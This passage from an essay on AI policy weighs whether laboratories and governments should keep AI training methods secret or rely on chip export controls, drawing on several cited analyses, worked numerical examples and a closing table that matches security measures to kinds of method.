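Such a halt would depend on monitoring large clusters of chips, and better methods reduce the number of chips a dangerous project needs. Barnett and Scher therefore suggest that governments and developers may need to restrict the publication of "high-risk algorithmic secrets". They also raise the possibility of discouraging research into more efficient methods.

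Suppose it takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train a dangerous model, and researchers publish methods that cut this tenfold. Inspectors would then have to watch every cluster that could carry out 10²⁵ FLOP in a reasonable time, and there are many more of those. Their job would be little easier if the leading laboratories had already moved on to better methods. Shelf life limits how long a method gives a competitor an advantage, but an outdated method can still make a dangerous project cheaper for everyone else.

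The proposal depends on two uncertain premises. The first, which many people in the field dispute, is that more capable AI is dangerous enough to justify holding back useful research. The second is that unpublished methods would stay rare. Barnett and Scher suggest they might, because good ideas could become harder to find and years of private research could widen the gap between what laboratories and the public know. They treat the costs as an open question, and their agenda is a list of about 400 research questions rather than a finished policy.

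Barnett and Scher also ask whether strong security could do harm by hiding AI projects from other countries. Countries that agreed to a halt would have to check on each other. Even without an agreement, a government that can see a rival's progress may be less likely to assume the worst. They describe a possible future in which countries deter each other from racing ahead by threatening sabotage. For that to work, security would have to be strong enough to stop terrorists from stealing a system but weak enough for other governments to monitor the project, and it would be hard to set it at that level.

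### The case against controlling ideas

Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, considers what governments should do if progress starts to depend more on new ideas than on larger training runs. He says that controlling the ideas themselves could let governments leave ordinary users alone, but he rejects it as a main strategy. He thinks that regulators would struggle to know which ideas to control, that making researchers register promising ones would be a heavy burden, and that governments could easily abuse the power to restrict ideas.

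Caputo adds that ideas spread quickly anyway, and cites R1's appearance a few months after o1. This is good evidence that a well-prepared rival can quickly reproduce a compact method, but much weaker evidence that the same holds for a large training pipeline or a rival starting from nothing.

Caputo's other objections apply to governments more than to companies. A laboratory that keeps its own methods secret doesn't need a register of ideas or any power over other researchers. So someone could accept everything he says about regulation and still think laboratories should guard their methods better.

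He would rather have regulators learn more about what developers are doing than control information. If there were too many companies to watch, regulators could follow each promising technical approach instead, since there are probably fewer of those than companies. He also mentions patent buyouts, in which a government pays an inventor for the rights to an invention. A buyout could give the government legal control over who uses a dangerous method and still reward the inventor. It would not keep the method secret, because a foreign rival could read the patent.

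Caputo makes an exception for "extremely narrow and dangerous domains". Brass-Gershovich and colleagues similarly point out that spreading a technique for better medical reasoning has very different consequences from spreading one that makes weapons of mass destruction easier to develop. They take no position on which methods to protect, but say the question is highly contested for methods that improve AI in general, and that the answer may change as AI becomes more capable. Most of the disputed methods are of this general kind, so agreement about weapons leaves most of the dispute unresolved.

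### What computer security suggests about openness

Some of the best arguments for openness come from computer security. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy captures the system. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) describes how his view became standard among security specialists. Developers now often invite outsiders to look for flaws and pay those who find them. Before the US standards agency adopts a new encryption method, for example, it publishes the candidates so that anyone can try to break them.

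Hall and colleagues accept that hiding a well-designed system can make an attacker's job harder, but they object to relying on secrecy. An owner who thinks nobody will look inside may leave serious flaws unrepaired, and attackers may find them anyway.

They apply this to the transparency of AI systems in general. It is a good argument for letting outsiders test safeguards, but it applies less well to training methods. A cipher's design can be public because its users rely on a separate secret key, which they can change if someone steals it. A laboratory whose efficient training method leaks has lost the secret itself and cannot replace it. When planning, laboratories can still learn from Kerckhoffs that a company is in a weak position, however good its security is, if it would lose its whole lead when one sentence got out.

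Security researchers also compromise between secrecy and openness. They usually tell the developer about a flaw first, then publish after allowing time for a repair. A laboratory could likewise delay publishing its methods. In the model, publishing the small trick at month 4 doesn't help the rival, which needs a month to copy it and would have had it working at month 5 anyway. Publishing the complex method at month 4 wouldn't help the rival either, unless it could also hire people who had used the method. Weaker rivals that would have taken years to discover the method would gain much more. A delay therefore works well against close competitors but poorly against the small, dangerous groups that worry Barnett and Scher.

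### Controlling chips instead

Chips are much easier to control than ideas. Barnett and Scher give four reasons: large numbers of chips are detectable, advanced training needs many of them, they are easy to count, and only a few companies make them. None of this is true of a training method, which a person can memorize and take elsewhere.

Amodei told the CFR audience that keeping advanced chips out of China was the most important policy for US national security. He argued that DeepSeek's efficiency made export controls more important, though some people had taken it as proof that the controls had failed. If better methods cut the cost of an adequate model from $1 billion to $10 million, a company with $1 billion to spend can build a much better model, so more chips still lead to more capability however good the methods become.

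A laboratory's advantage in effective compute is roughly its advantage in chips multiplied by its advantage in methods. Suppose an American laboratory has three times as many chips as a Chinese one, and secret methods that double what each chip can do:

| | Methods stay secret | Methods leak |
|---|---|---|
| Chip controls hold | Sixfold advantage | Threefold advantage |
| Chip controls fail | Twofold advantage | No advantage |

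An advantage in chips remains even if methods leak or the rival has a good idea of its own. Amodei therefore has good reason to put chips first. He also wanted government help against the theft of methods, and the two policies do not conflict.

Chip controls are less effective at keeping a rival from ever reaching a particular level of capability. If the laboratory with a third of the compute has the latest methods, and they improve threefold a year, it reaches any given level a year late. If they improve sixfold a year, the delay is about seven months. Such a delay can be enough for a government that mainly wants to stay ahead, but not for one that wants to keep a dangerous capability out of a rival's hands permanently.

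Chip controls can also make stolen methods more valuable, because a rival needs chips for the experiments that lead to new methods. If a shortage increased the time needed to discover the complex method from 10 months to 16 but did not affect copying, the leaked document would save the rival nine months instead of three. A shortage would slow copying too, but probably by less. A government that restricts chips should therefore expect more attempts to steal methods.

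The main doubt about chip controls is whether chips will remain so important. Caputo thinks the controls would become useless if progress came to depend on new ideas or better data. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that the computing power used to train leading models grows about fivefold a year, compared with threefold for methods. On a logarithmic scale, chips then account for about 60% of the growth in effective compute. Gundlach and colleagues also found that the largest gains from new methods increase with scale, so a shortage of chips should limit what a rival gains from a stolen idea. Reasoning models also need a lot of computing power to run, and Caputo acknowledges that this could preserve the advantage of whoever has the most chips.

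Chips can also get past the controls. Amodei said some of DeepSeek's chips had been smuggled, though he thought smuggling millions would be very hard. He estimated in March 2025 that Nvidia was about four years ahead of Huawei, the main Chinese chipmaker, and that the gap would take 10 or 20 years to close. He conceded that the controls might encourage China to close it sooner. Barnett and Scher also ask whether the controls push allies away or lead Chinese researchers to find more efficient methods. Amodei is not neutral, because his company would benefit from weaker Chinese competition, but his argument about chips and methods does not depend on his motives.

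### What secrecy costs

The effect of a small slowdown in research compounds. If methods normally improve threefold a year and security slows this by 10%, a laboratory needs about 12% more compute after one year to match what it could otherwise have done. After three years it needs about 39% more, which would be an extra $390 million a year for a laboratory that spends $1 billion a year on training. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect security to conflict with productivity more for methods than for model weights, because guarding what people know means restricting more of their daily work.

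Secrecy also makes it harder for a laboratory to find its own mistakes. Outsiders could correct OpenAI's 2020 scaling rule only because OpenAI had published it. In the graphite case, the Germans had no outside figure to check their own against. Sharing a method can also lead to improvements. The ByteDance team built on DeepSeek's method and published four improvements that DeepSeek was free to use.

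Research on safety could suffer too. Anthropic has long worked on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models. Amodei told the CFR audience that this work had no commercial value in its first four years and that the company published all of it so that others could benefit. A laboratory could exempt such research from its secrecy rules, but some methods, such as RLHF, make models both easier to control and more useful. If the inventors of RLHF had kept it secret for its commercial value, other companies would have had to release models that were harder to control.

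Outsiders already find it hard to examine AI systems. Hall and colleagues report that the terms of service of many prominent AI tools forbid or discourage the work needed to find flaws, and that some researchers have had to remove parts of their findings. Stricter secrecy about training could make this worse, since some problems are easier to understand for researchers who know how the developer trained the model. A laboratory can reduce this harm by showing its methods in confidence to a few inspectors. That helps a government learn about risks, but it loses the benefit of many independent researchers examining the same system.

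The loss of foreign talent is the hardest effect to estimate. At the fourth of RAND's five security levels, a company may limit employees' foreign travel, search them when they leave a secure area, and require them to report personal relationships. Such rules would probably deter many good researchers, and rules based on nationality would exclude some. The effect might be large, because a large share of top AI researchers at US institutions took their first degree in China. A researcher who leaves for a rival also takes know-how, which in the model was worth more than the leaked document. As Qian Xuesen's career in China shows, driving an expert away can harm a country more than trusting them would.

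Companies do not bear all of these costs or receive all of the benefits. Aschenbrenner points out that a laboratory that accepts a 10% slowdown may fall behind domestic competitors, even if the country would be better off if every laboratory accepted it. Similarly, most of the benefit of publishing a safety technique goes to others. Left to themselves, companies will probably keep too much from independent researchers and too little from spies. A government can address both problems by setting a minimum level of security for all leading laboratories and by requiring or paying for the publication of safety research.

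### Matching measures to methods

How strictly to protect a method that gives a competitive advantage should depend mainly on how soon a rival would find it unaided and how much know-how it needs. But methods that make weapons of mass destruction easier to build deserve strict protection even if a leading rival already has them, because other groups may not.

A laboratory often won't know at first how soon rivals will catch up. Since it can't undo publication, it can start by restricting a promising method to a few people and review the decision every few months. Rivals' papers give some indication of how close they are. For example, DeepSeek's paper on GRPO could have helped OpenAI judge this before it released o1.

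Since one method can leak in several forms, a laboratory needs basic security everywhere, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend. It still has to decide where to spend extra effort, and for that a rough guide is better than none:

| Kind of method | Example | Measures that suit it | What to avoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, and rivals will not find it soon | The Chinchilla rule, if its inventors had kept it secret | Tell very few people, train them to be careful in conversation, and delay publication until rivals are close | Relying on encrypted files, since anyone who knows the method can repeat it |
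| Short, and rivals will find it soon | GRPO | Basic security and a delay of a few months before publication | Costly restrictions on staff, which would outlast the advantage |
| Complex | A full training pipeline with its data and experiment logs | Restrict and monitor access to the files, and give experienced staff good reasons to stay | Assuming that know-how makes stolen files useless |
| Already public | The transformer | No secrecy about the idea, protection for any private improvements, and chip controls if a government wants to limit its use | Restricting discussion of what rivals can already read |
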